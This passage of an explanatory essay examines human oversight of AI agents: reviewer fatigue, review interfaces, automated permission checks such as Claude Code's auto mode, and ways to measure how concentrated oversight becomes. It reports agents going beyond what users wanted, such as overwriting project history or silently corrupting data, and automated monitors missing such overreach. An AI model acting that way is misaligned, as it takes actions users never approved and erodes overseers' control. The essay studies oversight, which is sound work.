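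Finally, overseers often lack the evidence to judge an action, however alert they are. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, participants made at least one check beyond the required ones, but they fixed only 28 defects. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

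Participants usually did not realise when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). A company that counts approvals, or asks its reviewers how carefully they work, measures only the first two. Seeing the results of the first three tasks seemed to help. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, mainly because their checks were better targeted, although practice may also have helped.

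A permission prompt usually provides less evidence than these tasks did, since it shows one command without the history that led to it. But more information doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 technology workers, using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error.

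The researchers then built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting screenshots. Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 in the ordinary interface. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77 percent against 73. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 in the new interface and 3.6 in the old one. One likely reason is that the interface put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's log described as met, even if the log was mistaken. The study was too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but it does show that a review tool can make people more confident in wrong answers without making them much more accurate.

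### A model in which more review does harm

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make them miss dangerous ones that they would otherwise have caught. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of actions reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to review number C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches a floor of 20 percent. The table shows the results when C is 50.

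| Actions sent to the reviewer, of 125 | Reliability on the last action | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 70 | 60% | 94% |
| 90 | 20% | 82% |
| 125 | 20% | 64% |

Of the 125 actions in Turan's set, 83 are dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. If these are spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions catches about 54 of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who sees only 90 actions does at least as well if those 90 include 66 or more of the dangerous ones. In the simulation, the best policy was to send the reviewer roughly the 90 riskiest actions. The share of danger stopped therefore rises and then falls as the reviewer gets more actions. When the reviewer starts to tire after 50 actions, the best policy lets 22 percent of the danger through and full review lets through 39 percent. When the reviewer starts to tire after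 only 10, those figures rise to 56 and 69 percent.

The curve depends on the assumed fatigue function and on how actions reach the reviewer. If the reviewer saw a random 90 of the 125 actions, only about 60 would be dangerous, and the reviewer would catch about 49 of them, fewer than by reviewing all 125. In this model, reviewing more actions is counterproductive only when harmless ones tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives, so restricting review helps only if the automated check can identify the safer actions. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding the others at the end would do no damage. This might work for a batch of finished changes, but an agent waiting for approval can't submit its future actions in order of risk.

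The 1,053 testers fell far short of the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If the reviewer's reliability started at 17 percent and declined in the same proportions, the best policy would stop about 13 percent of the danger, and full review would stop about 10 percent. Sending the reviewer fewer actions would still be better, but the gain would be small compared with the danger that gets through under either policy.

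### Changing what people have to approve

One response is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present the related changes together. But the timing matters. In a study of 48 people reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81 percent preferred confirmations at selected points during a task to a single one at the end. These checkpoints also reduced the total time, because users caught early mistakes before the agent built on them. With one confirmation at the end, some users didn't know which step to check.

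The objection to larger decisions is that each one hides more detail. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55 percent of developers said large or multi-file changes were hard to review. Approving a plan avoids reviewing the changes themselves, but some of the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated a good plan as proof of good work. The agent that duplicated one fly's data did so while following a sound plan.

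Decisions made entirely in advance may be worse still. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group began by writing four standing rules for the agent. In the initial randomised sample, this group, which had only 16 members, blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who judged each action. Rule-writers approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that their rules sent back to them, compared with 40 percent among people who judged every action. The rules determined which actions came back, so this second comparison doesn't show that writing rules made anyone less careful.

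Another option is to make people think before they approve. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. These steps are meant to counter automation bias and the temptation to accept a ready-made answer. Unlike a click, they also leave a record that an auditor can examine.

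But giving reasons takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that slow them down. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 100 prompts a day would add 50 minutes of work. People under that pressure could easily start pasting in the same sentence, which would make the company's record longer without improving the review. Sincere reasons can also be poor. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants had to explain their verdicts, and several accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed logical. They gave their reasons after deciding, so this isn't a direct test of the proposal, but it suggests that it would help to ask for specific evidence, such as which file a command will delete and whether a backup exists.

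Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in agents' work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Planting errors means reviewers see bad actions more often, and it directly measures how well they detect them. It also takes up review time, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn this kind of monitoring into workplace surveillance.

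The most far-reaching response is to stop asking people about routine actions and let software decide, as Claude Code's auto mode does. According to Anthropic, low-risk actions skip the check, including reading files and editing them inside the project folder, where developers can usually undo a change. The model that judges the rest receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

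This removes fatigue, but the check makes its own mistakes. The version that Anthropic tested before the experiment missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user would know this at once on reading the approval prompt. A fault in the check also affects everyone who relies on it, whereas one careless approver affects only a few projects.

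Whether auto mode improves safety therefore depends on what it replaces. It is a clear gain for people who had switched off all permission checks, and the experiment suggests it is also a gain for people who approve by reflex. Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

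That advice depends on people still being able to do such reviews well. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when they have to step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. They recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which takes up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

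## What concentration of oversight means and how to measure it

People who worry that oversight of AI agents is becoming concentrated may mean that a few people do most of the reviews, hold the authority to stop an agent, or carry the blame for mistakes. They may also mean that each overseer has more actions to cover. The remedies differ. Sharing out reviews more evenly helps if two reviewers are overworked, but it doesn't change a rule that only a department head can shut an agent down.

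### Work, authority, blame and load

For example, on a day when the company's agents take 1,200 actions, each of the ten overseers reviews 120. Any overseer can stop an agent, and the company holds all ten jointly responsible for mistakes.

Suppose the overseers start choosing their own reviews, and two of them end up doing 420 each while the other eight do 45 each. The work has become concentrated, but all ten can still stop an agent and they still share the responsibility. The company could instead concentrate authority by leaving the reviews as they were and withdrawing eight overseers' permission to stop an agent, so that those eight have to escalate anything suspicious to the other two. Or it could concentrate blame by naming one overseer in its policy as responsible for everything the agents do, without changing anyone's work or permissions.

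*Load per overseer*, the number of agent actions for each overseer, is a separate measure. If the agents' output grows to 120,000 actions a day, the load rises from 120 to 12,000, even though each person still does 120 reviews and the reviews are divided as equally as before. Load can also fall while reviewing becomes more concentrated. If the agents still take 1,200 actions a day and the company hires ten more overseers but gives them nothing to review, the load halves to 60, while half the team does all the reviews.

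### Measuring how unevenly people share the work

The average number of reviews per person doesn't measure concentration, because it is 120 whether the ten overseers share the work equally or two of them do most of it. The simplest alternative is the share of reviews done by the busiest people. The top two do 20 percent of the reviews in the even team and 70 percent in the uneven one. This measure is easy to explain, but someone has to choose how many people to count as the busiest, and it doesn't reflect how the others divide the remaining reviews. The top two would still do 70 percent if a third person did the remaining 360 reviews and seven people did none.

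The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income, takes everyone into account. It compares the typical gap between two people with the average:

G = average gap between two overseers / (2 × average number of reviews)

The average gap is the average difference in counts between two overseers picked at random, where the same person can be picked twice. In the uneven team, 32 percent of such pairs contain one busy overseer and one of the other eight, whose counts differ by 375. The remaining pairs have no gap, so the average gap is 120, and dividing it by 240 gives a Gini of 0.50. Equal shares give 0, and one person doing everything gives 0.9, the highest possible value for ten people. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) applied the measure to code review because a small core of reviewers did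 most of the work in the projects studied, which made averages misleading.

The *Herfindahl index*, which comes from the study of market competition, is the sum of the squares of the reviewers' shares of the work. It equals the chance that two reviews picked at random came from the same person. For the uneven team it is 2 × 0.35² + 8 × 0.0375², or about 0.256. Its inverse, the *effective number of reviewers*, is the size of a team with the same index whose members all do equal numbers of reviews. For the uneven team of ten, this is about 3.9.

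| Measure | Ten do 120 each | Two do 420, eight do 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reviews per overseer | 120 | 120 |
| Share of the busiest two | 20% | 70% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.50 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.10 | 0.256 |
| Effective number of reviewers | 10 | 3.9 |
| Time per action for the busiest two | 3 minutes | 51 seconds |

The last row assumes that everyone still spends six hours a day on review. Two people make most of the decisions and do so in a hurry, while the other eight have eight minutes for each action. A manager who calculated the Gini from hours would miss this problem, because all ten work equally long and the result would be 0.

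The same formulas measure the concentration of authority if one counts final decisions instead of reviews. If eight of ten overseers have to escalate decisions to the other two, who split them equally, the team can have ten effective reviewers but only two effective deciders.

Thresholds from competition law are unsuitable for measuring the concentration of oversight. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* on mergers expresses shares as percentages, so the index runs up to 10,000, and it treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A team of five people who split their reviews equally would score 2,000, and a team would need at least six reviewers to fall below the threshold.

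### Ways to get the wrong answer

A review log lists only the people who reviewed something, so a Gini calculated from the log alone can miss inequality. Suppose the busy two take over all the work and do 600 reviews each. The Gini for the ten-person team rises to 0.8, but the Gini for the two people in the log is 0. The effective number of reviewers correctly falls from 3.9 to 2 in either case, because a person with no reviews adds nothing to the sum of squares. It doesn't show how many idle colleagues could help, though, so an analyst still needs a list of everyone eligible.

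Counting approvals instead of effective reviews can also distort the result. Suppose the eight overseers with eight minutes per action detect 80 percent of bad actions, while the busy two detect 20 percent. Multiplying each person's reviews by their detection rate gives 36 effective reviews for each of the eight and 84 for each of the busy two. The busy two then account for only 37 percent of effective reviews, and the effective number of reviewers rises from 3.9 to 8.5. But the team does 456 effective reviews in total, compared with 960 if everyone did 120 reviews and detected 80 percent of bad actions. Concentration looks lower because the busiest people review badly, so the effective number of reviewers should be reported with the total number of effective reviews.

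The time between an action's arrival and its review is a poor measure of the reviewer's attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' proposed changes on GitHub. The median time from the opening of a change to its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. But from the first tenth of their reviews to the last, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and approvals rose from 28 to 42 percent. Yu and colleagues think changes waited longer in a queue and then got less inspection. They can't rule out that the agents had improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

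Measuring trivial and grave actions together can hide concentration where it matters most. Suppose ten overseers review 1,140 small edits and 60 large payments in a day. One overseer reviews all the payments and 60 edits, and the others review 120 edits each. The overall Gini is 0, but the effective number of reviewers for payments is 1. Calculating the figures separately for each class of action solves this but makes them noisier. If a lottery assigned the 60 payments among the ten overseers, the Gini for payments would still average about 0.2, so an analyst should collect several weeks of payments before drawing conclusions from a value like that.

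Pooling teams can hide concentration or make it appear where there is none. If ten teams each rely on one overseer and leave the rest idle, the pooled log contains ten equally busy people, and the effective number of reviewers is 10, the same as in the even team. Yet each team would have no active reviewer if its overseer fell ill. Now suppose five people in a busy department do 200 reviews each and five in a quiet one do 40 each. Neither department has any inequality, but the pooled Gini is 0.33. The right unit to measure is a group of people who could take over each other's reviews.

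Software causes a similar problem because it now does a lot of the reviewing. For some coding agents, automated reviews outnumber human ones, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five agents. If an automated check decides 118,800 of a day's 120,000 actions and ten people share the other 1,200 equally, the effective number of reviewers is 10 for the people alone and 1.02 with the check included. Both figures are useful, because the first describes how people divide their work and the second shows that nearly every decision depends on one piece of software. Whoever sets that software's threshold has more influence over what the agents do than any of the ten reviewers, but would not appear in a log of human reviews.

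Separating people from software is difficult. Hajari and colleagues removed automated accounts by searching for "bot" in their names and for unusually high activity, then checking by hand. That worked for the older projects they studied, but *chaoss metrics in 2026* (2026), a blog post about open-source statistics, points out that an agent can now post through a person's own access token at plausible hours. The post gives the example of a maintainer who checks and merges an agent's change. The maintainer appears to have approved their own work if the agent used the maintainer's credentials, but the same check looks like an independent review if the agent had its own account.

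### How many people a team can afford to lose

None of these measures shows whether anyone could replace the busiest reviewers. Software engineers measure this kind of dependence by the *truck factor* or *bus factor*. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) quotes the usual definition, which is the number of people who would have to "be hit by a truck (or quit)" before a project is in serious trouble.

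*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a common method of estimating the truck factor. The method uses the history of the code to identify the experts on each file. It then removes the person who is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no expert. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

A threshold of half is too lenient for oversight, since a company in which nobody can judge payments is in trouble even if many people can judge code. A better measure of fragility is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave an important class of actions without a competent overseer. To find it, count for each class the people who can recognise a bad action and have the authority to stop it, then take the lowest count. If all ten overseers can judge code edits, four can judge payments and one can judge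 deletions from the production database, the result is one. A team with a Gini of 0 can still have a result of one. Even if nobody resigns, deletions go uncovered one working day in ten if each person is away that often. A second competent person would cut that to about one day in 100 if the two people's absences are independent.

CHAOSS, a project that defines statistics for open-source communities, has a simpler measure called the *Contributor Absence Factor*, which is the smallest number of people responsible for half of all contributions. Applied to reviews, it is five for the even team and two for the uneven one. The uneven team would therefore pass the example check in openCode's *Contributor Absence Factor*, which requires a factor of at least two over six months. But the factor counts only people who do the work, not others who could. *chaoss metrics in 2026* notes that it is the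 same for a project with one engaged maintainer as for one whose only maintainer has left behind a working access token.

Spreading the work can even make a team more fragile. Hajari and colleagues simulated this with more than 80,000 past code reviews from five projects, replacing one reviewer in each with someone chosen by a rule. They counted a file as at risk if at most one active developer had written or reviewed any of it. WhoDo, a rule from Microsoft that favours knowledgeable people with few open reviews, cut the Gini of review work by 11 percent but raised the number of files at risk by 46 percent, because it often picked people with little commitment to the project. A rule that favoured regular contributors raised the Gini by 13 percent but cut the files at risk by 18 percent. A combined rule reduced both, the Gini by 12 percent and the files at risk by 28 percent. When few people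 knew the files in a change, it chose committed developers who had something to learn, and otherwise it used WhoDo.

These results depend on the assumption that people who review a file understand it. When Hajari and colleagues counted only authors as knowledgeable, an average of 80 percent of files were at risk. Counting reviewers as well reduced this to 33 percent. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade and Tüzün, 2022) added data on code reviews and meetings, and its estimates were slightly better than those of an earlier method based on authorship.

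AI agents weaken the assumption that the people named in a code's records understand it. In *The Substrate Collapse*, Wheeler (2026) argues that writing code used to force people to understand it, at least for a while, whereas someone who merges an agent's code may understand all of it or none. Wheeler concludes that authorship records have become useless for locating knowledge and that no reweighting can repair them. The argument doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the records may still carry some information and Wheeler doesn't measure how much. But since someone can merge an agent's code without understanding it, a name in an approval log doesn't prove competence.

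Wheeler would test understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict how a system will behave on inputs they haven't seen. Planted cases in each class of action can test overseers' understanding too, but there have to be many of them. Someone who catches 8 of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

### Records an organisation needs

The data that Yu and colleagues used gave the reviewer, the agent, the outcome, the time and details of each change. That is enough to calculate how active reviewers share the work, but not who else could have reviewed an action or who was competent to. To calculate all the measures of concentration and fragility, an organisation needs:

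- the total number of agent actions, by team and by class of risk, including those that no person reviewed;
- a dated list of everyone eligible to review each class, including people who reviewed nothing;
- for each review, the person or software responsible, and whose credentials the agent used;
- the times when the action arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they decided;
- the outcome, any escalation, and who made the final decision;
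- who can stop each agent, who can change the automated check's settings, and whom the company holds responsible for mistakes;
- each overseer's results on planted cases, by class of action.

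## Why growing volume might concentrate oversight, and why it might not

Oversight doesn't have to end up in fewer hands as AI agents act more every year, though a common argument holds that it must because the number of people able to check them barely grows. When the agents in the running example go from 1,200 to 120,000 actions a day, each of the ten overseers still does 120 reviews, or 10 percent of all reviews, and only the number of unreviewed actions grows.

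The same is true if some people have less time than others. Once everyone is fully occupied, each person's share of the reviews equals their share of the team's capacity. If one of the ten works half days, that person does 60 of the team's 1,140 reviews, or about 5 percent, however many actions are waiting.

Growth can even make oversight less concentrated. Suppose the agents take only 600 actions a day. Two eager overseers do 120 reviews each, which is all they have time for, and the other eight do 45 each. The eager two do 40 percent of the reviews. If the volume doubles, the other eight have to review the additional actions, and the eager pair's share falls to 20 percent.

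Anyone who expects oversight to concentrate among a few people therefore needs a reason beyond growing volume. Judging agents' work may take rarer skill than producing it, automated checks may leave people only the hard cases, company rules may let only a few people decide, the junior work that trains experts may be disappearing, or tired reviewers may quit.

### Scarce skill and the cases that software leaves

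Agents let people start work that they couldn't do themselves. An employee who has never written a database query can ask an agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent will write and run the command. But only someone who knows the database can judge whether the command will delete anything else. As agents spread, many more people can produce such commands, while the number who can judge them stays the same.

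Judging an action can be easier than performing it, though. A clerk can compare an invoice with a purchase order without being able to negotiate the purchase. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses the term "easy verification" for work that takes much less effort to check than to understand fully, such as a mathematical proof. How scarce skilled reviewers are therefore depends on which actions reach them.

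Automated checks increase the share of hard cases among the actions people review. Suppose 0.6 percent of the agents' actions are hard cases that only two of the ten overseers, both senior, can judge. At 1,200 actions a day, there are about seven hard cases, which take 20 minutes in total to review. At 120,000 actions a day, there are 720. If an automated check clears 118,800 ordinary actions, people review the remaining 1,200, of which 480 are ordinary and 720 are hard.

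If the seniors keep to three minutes per case, they review 240 hard cases between them. The other eight overseers review the 480 ordinary ones, or 60 each. The seniors then do a third of all reviews, leaving 480 hard cases unreviewed. After a five-day week, the backlog would take them another ten working days to clear. If they instead rush through all 720 hard cases, they do 60 percent of the reviews but have at most a minute for each, so they will probably miss a larger share of the bad ones.

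| | Seniors keep to three minutes | Seniors rush |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews by each senior | 120 | 360 |
| Reviews by each of the other eight | 60 | 60 |
| Seniors' share of all reviews | 33% | 60% |
| Effective number of reviewers | 9 | 5 |
| Hard cases left waiting each day | 480 | 0 |

Even the seniors' 33 percent share arises partly because the company leaves the other eight reviewers without cases for half the day. If it gives them another 480 actions to review, drawn at random from those the check cleared, everyone does 120 reviews again and the seniors' share falls back to 20 percent, but the 480 hard cases are still waiting. A shortage of skilled reviewers therefore creates a queue, and it concentrates total review work only if the seniors speed up, work longer hours or have colleagues with little to do. Whether or not total work becomes more concentrated, the same two people make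 every decision about the hard cases.

The example assumes that the cases software can't settle need a senior, but often someone else can settle them. An automated check may be unable to tell whether a user agreed to a deletion, but the user knows. A payment to a new supplier's account may need a phone call that any of the ten could make. The seniors come under pressure only when more than 240 cases a day require their knowledge, which in the example happens at 40,000 actions a day.

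### Why organisations send hard problems to a few people

Economists have a general theory of why organisations pass difficult problems upwards. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) argues that when it is hard to know in advance who can solve a problem, the solution is for production workers to learn to handle common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. Most people then don't have to learn things they would rarely use, and the specialists don't spend their time on routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of later research, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that early empirical studies supported many of the theory's main implications.

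Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to a two-layer version of this theory. A worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of the problems that come up and asks a "solver" about the rest. Each question takes up a fraction h of the time the worker spends on one task, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can then support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

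workers. Suppose a question takes half as long as a task. If workers solve 80 percent of their problems, one solver can support 10 of them, and if they solve 90 percent, one solver can support 20. Applied to oversight, this means that halving the share of actions that agents escalate doubles the number of agents each senior can cover. A small group at the top can therefore result from capable workers who seldom need help, as well as from a shortage of experts.

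In the extended model, all AI agents have the same level of knowledge and computing power is plentiful, so human time is the bottleneck. If the agents know about as much as an ordinary worker, they make routine work cheap, which increases the demand for solvers and draws more people into that role. If they know as much as a solver, they compete with human solvers, and the least knowledgeable human solvers move back to routine work.

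The table shows what the model implies if people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a question takes half as long as a task.

| | No AI | AI that solves 42.5% of problems | AI that solves 85% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are solvers | 24% | 47% | 15% |
| Workers, human or AI, supported by the most knowledgeable person | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |

The weaker AI spreads problem-solving among twice as many people. The best expert supports fewer workers than before, because the AI agents get stuck more often than the human workers they replaced. The stronger AI leaves fewer human solvers, and the best of them supports more workers. The theory therefore predicts concentration only once AI is good enough.

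Software development may have reached that point. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that leading systems now resolve well over 90 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source code. But those problems come with tests that show whether a fix works, and much of a company's own work has no such tests.

Workers in the model always know when they can't solve a problem, so they ask for help. But the agent that duplicated one fly's data didn't ask anyone, and its output looked fine. Overseers also have to search for errors that nobody has reported, and the formula doesn't count that time. A senior could therefore cover fewer agents than the formula predicts.

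In the model, everyone also ranks on a single scale, so the best expert can solve every problem that anyone else can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and treats knowledge as having several dimensions, so two people, or a person and a machine, may each be able to solve problems the other can't. A company might then depend on one person for payments, another for databases and a third for privacy law. Its review work would be less concentrated overall than if one person were best at everything, but each kind of decision could still depend on a single expert.

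### Rules that name a few deciders

A company can concentrate authority by changing who has to approve work, even when skill isn't scarce. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced such a rule after a series of outages. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relied on that report, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every code change made with AI. But Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. In a published correction, Amazon added that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

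Whatever Amazon did, if a rule like the one reported required a senior's signature on all 1,200 cases, the two seniors among the ten overseers would make every final decision, with 36 seconds for each. The other eight could only advise, even on the 480 cases they can judge themselves.

Growing volume doesn't cause this kind of concentration, and may well work against it. A longer queue for signatures gives the company more reason to let other people sign, which is much faster than training a new expert. But rules like this are attractive just after something has gone wrong, when managers may care more about looking careful than about delays.

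### Cheap production and expensive checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that the shortage of people who can check AI's work will get worse over time. In their model, each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether work was right. It might be milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler detects and years for an investment. Doubling the available computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't directly change the cost of verifying it.

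A company uses an agent if automating the task costs less than paying a person to do it, and has the result checked if it can afford the check. As automation gets cheaper, more tasks fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where using an agent is worthwhile but checking its work is not.

More experienced experts check faster, but their wages may be so much higher that each check costs more. For example, if wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, so each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to pay for expert checking mainly where the companies themselves would suffer large losses from mistakes, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to do without it where others bear the harm.

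They also think the best experts may cluster in a few "underwriters of record", firms with enough capital to insure agents' work. This would concentrate oversight across the whole market, even if every team inside those firms divided its reviews equally.

The conclusion that verification stays expensive depends heavily on how the model defines verification and its cost. The formula includes a cost for the entire feedback delay, on the grounds that the reviewer remains liable until the outcome is known. A ten-minute review of a five-year investment is therefore extremely expensive. That makes sense for an insurer, but if the reviewer is a salaried employee whose employer bears the losses, the review costs the company about ten minutes' pay. The model also classifies a check as execution once it becomes measurable and a machine can do it, such as a test that a program must pass, so verification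 remains scarce partly by definition.

### Losing the work that trains experts

The part of this model that bears most directly on future overseers is the "missing junior loop". People learn to judge work by doing it, usually starting with routine tasks, and those are often the easiest tasks to give to agents. Catalini and colleagues treat expertise S as a stock that education E and practice P build up and that wears away over time:

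yearly change in S = a × E^γ × P^(1 − γ) − b × S

Here a is the rate of learning, b is the rate at which expertise is lost, and γ is the weight of education relative to practice. Because education and practice are multiplied together, extra courses can't fully replace lost experience in most jobs. If the two have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and practice falls to a quarter of its former level, expertise eventually falls by half. If 5 percent of expertise is lost each year, the first half of that decline takes about 14 years, so a company could cut its junior work long before it noticed a shortage of reviewers.

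For the team of ten, training determines how long the bottleneck lasts. Reviewing 720 hard cases at three minutes each takes six seniors. The other four people would do the remaining 480 reviews, so everyone would again do 120. If one of the eight who aren't seniors learned to judge hard cases each year, the team would have six seniors in four years. If nobody learned, the bottleneck would remain, and if one senior left, the other would have to make every hard decision. Training could not keep up if the volume doubled every year, because the team would need 12 seniors after one year and has only ten people.

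Oversight becomes concentrated when the existing experts keep their skills but have no successors. If everyone's skills declined equally, the team would become worse at its job, but that alone wouldn't concentrate oversight.

Training can also suffer when no junior loses a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models experts who each hire several novices, and assumes that novices end up with the skill of the expert they worked for. Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each expert's project needs six novices. The best sixth of experts then employ all the novices. If automation cuts the number each project needs to three, those experts employ only half of the novices, and the next-best sixth employ the rest. Everyone still has a job and total output rises, but half of the novices now learn from weaker experts.

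Automation may also have the opposite effect, according to Ide, by reducing the time it takes to supervise a project so that the best experts can run more of them. If each could run more than twice as many in this example, more novices would learn from the best experts than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful effect better, possibly because current tools save too little of the experts' time or because the experts' attention limits how much they can supervise.

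Experts can lose skills too. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who gradually loses the ability to notice a strategic omission over two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts. Like Mitchell and colleagues, it recommends regular work without AI. Catalini and colleagues put more hope in simulated practice, which AI could make cheap and tailor to each learner. In the equation, simulated practice counts towards P in proportion to how realistic it is. It could work well for teaching people to recognise a fraudulent payment, because the trainer knows the right answer. It would be less useful for cases that even senior reviewers find ambiguous.

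Experts' work may also make them less necessary. Whenever a senior approves or blocks a hard case, the decision can become training data for the automated check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", because experts are paid for work that helps build their replacements. If training on their past decisions enabled the check to settle 480 of the 720 hard cases, the two overworked seniors could review the remaining 240 at their normal pace. But the check would also reproduce their mistakes, and future seniors would have fewer hard cases to learn from.

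### Reviewers who tire or leave

Overwork could concentrate oversight further by driving reviewers to quit. If one of the two seniors who each rush through 360 cases a day resigns, the other has to review all 720, at 30 seconds per case, and has an even stronger reason to leave.

Resignations concentrate oversight only if the people who leave are hard to replace. If one of ten interchangeable overseers resigns, each remaining person's share of the reviews rises from 10 to about 11 percent. The team does fewer reviews, but the nine still share them equally. If an overworked senior overseer resigns, the company might even train more people, which it could have put off while the senior was coping.

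Overseers may also stop paying attention without resigning, and Reid and colleagues note that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. If both seniors were approving by reflex, they would still account for 60 percent of the reviews in the log, but hardly any of those reviews would be effective.

### What could spread the work or remove it

The example so far has kept the number of overseers at ten as the number of agents grew. But if every user oversees their own agents, the number of overseers grows with the number of users. Suppose the company's 120,000 daily actions come from 400 employees whose agents take 300 actions each. If every employee spends half an hour a day on review, at three minutes per action, together they review 4,000 actions, more than three times as many as the ten specialists, and each employee does 0.25 percent of those reviews.

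Those reviews may not be very thorough. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, judging whether its steps are safe and anticipating the consequences. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* coped by skimming and by relying on test results as evidence that the code was correct. The study describes these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody could read everything. User oversight also leaves some bottlenecks in place. If 400 employees' agents all propose changes to the same database, its administrator still has to decide which ones to accept.

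Openly available AI models could make the checking of models less dependent on a few companies. Catalini and colleagues argue that when anyone can examine a model, outside researchers find faults that its developer's own safety team would miss. But these researchers check the model rather than each agent's actions, so they can't tell whether an agent has just paid the wrong supplier.

Better tools could let less experienced people judge harder cases. In the example, a tool would have to let the other eight overseers judge 480 of the 720 hard cases for all the work to get done. They would then have 960 cases and the seniors 240, which is 120 for each of the ten. Ide and Talamàs find some support for this in a version of their model where AI can only give advice. In that version, AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they can solve difficult problems without asking a human expert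 and don't have to compete with AI for routine work.

Advice helps only if the overseer can tell when it is wrong. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested barely improved people's accuracy and made them more confident in wrong answers. Catalini and colleagues warn that if one AI model checks another with similar blind spots, it may accept the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. An overseer who relied on such a tool could clear the seniors' queue without catching many more bad actions.

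A company can also assign reviews evenly instead of letting people choose them. This would prevent two eager overseers from taking most of the ordinary cases, but it can't help with a case that only two people understand.

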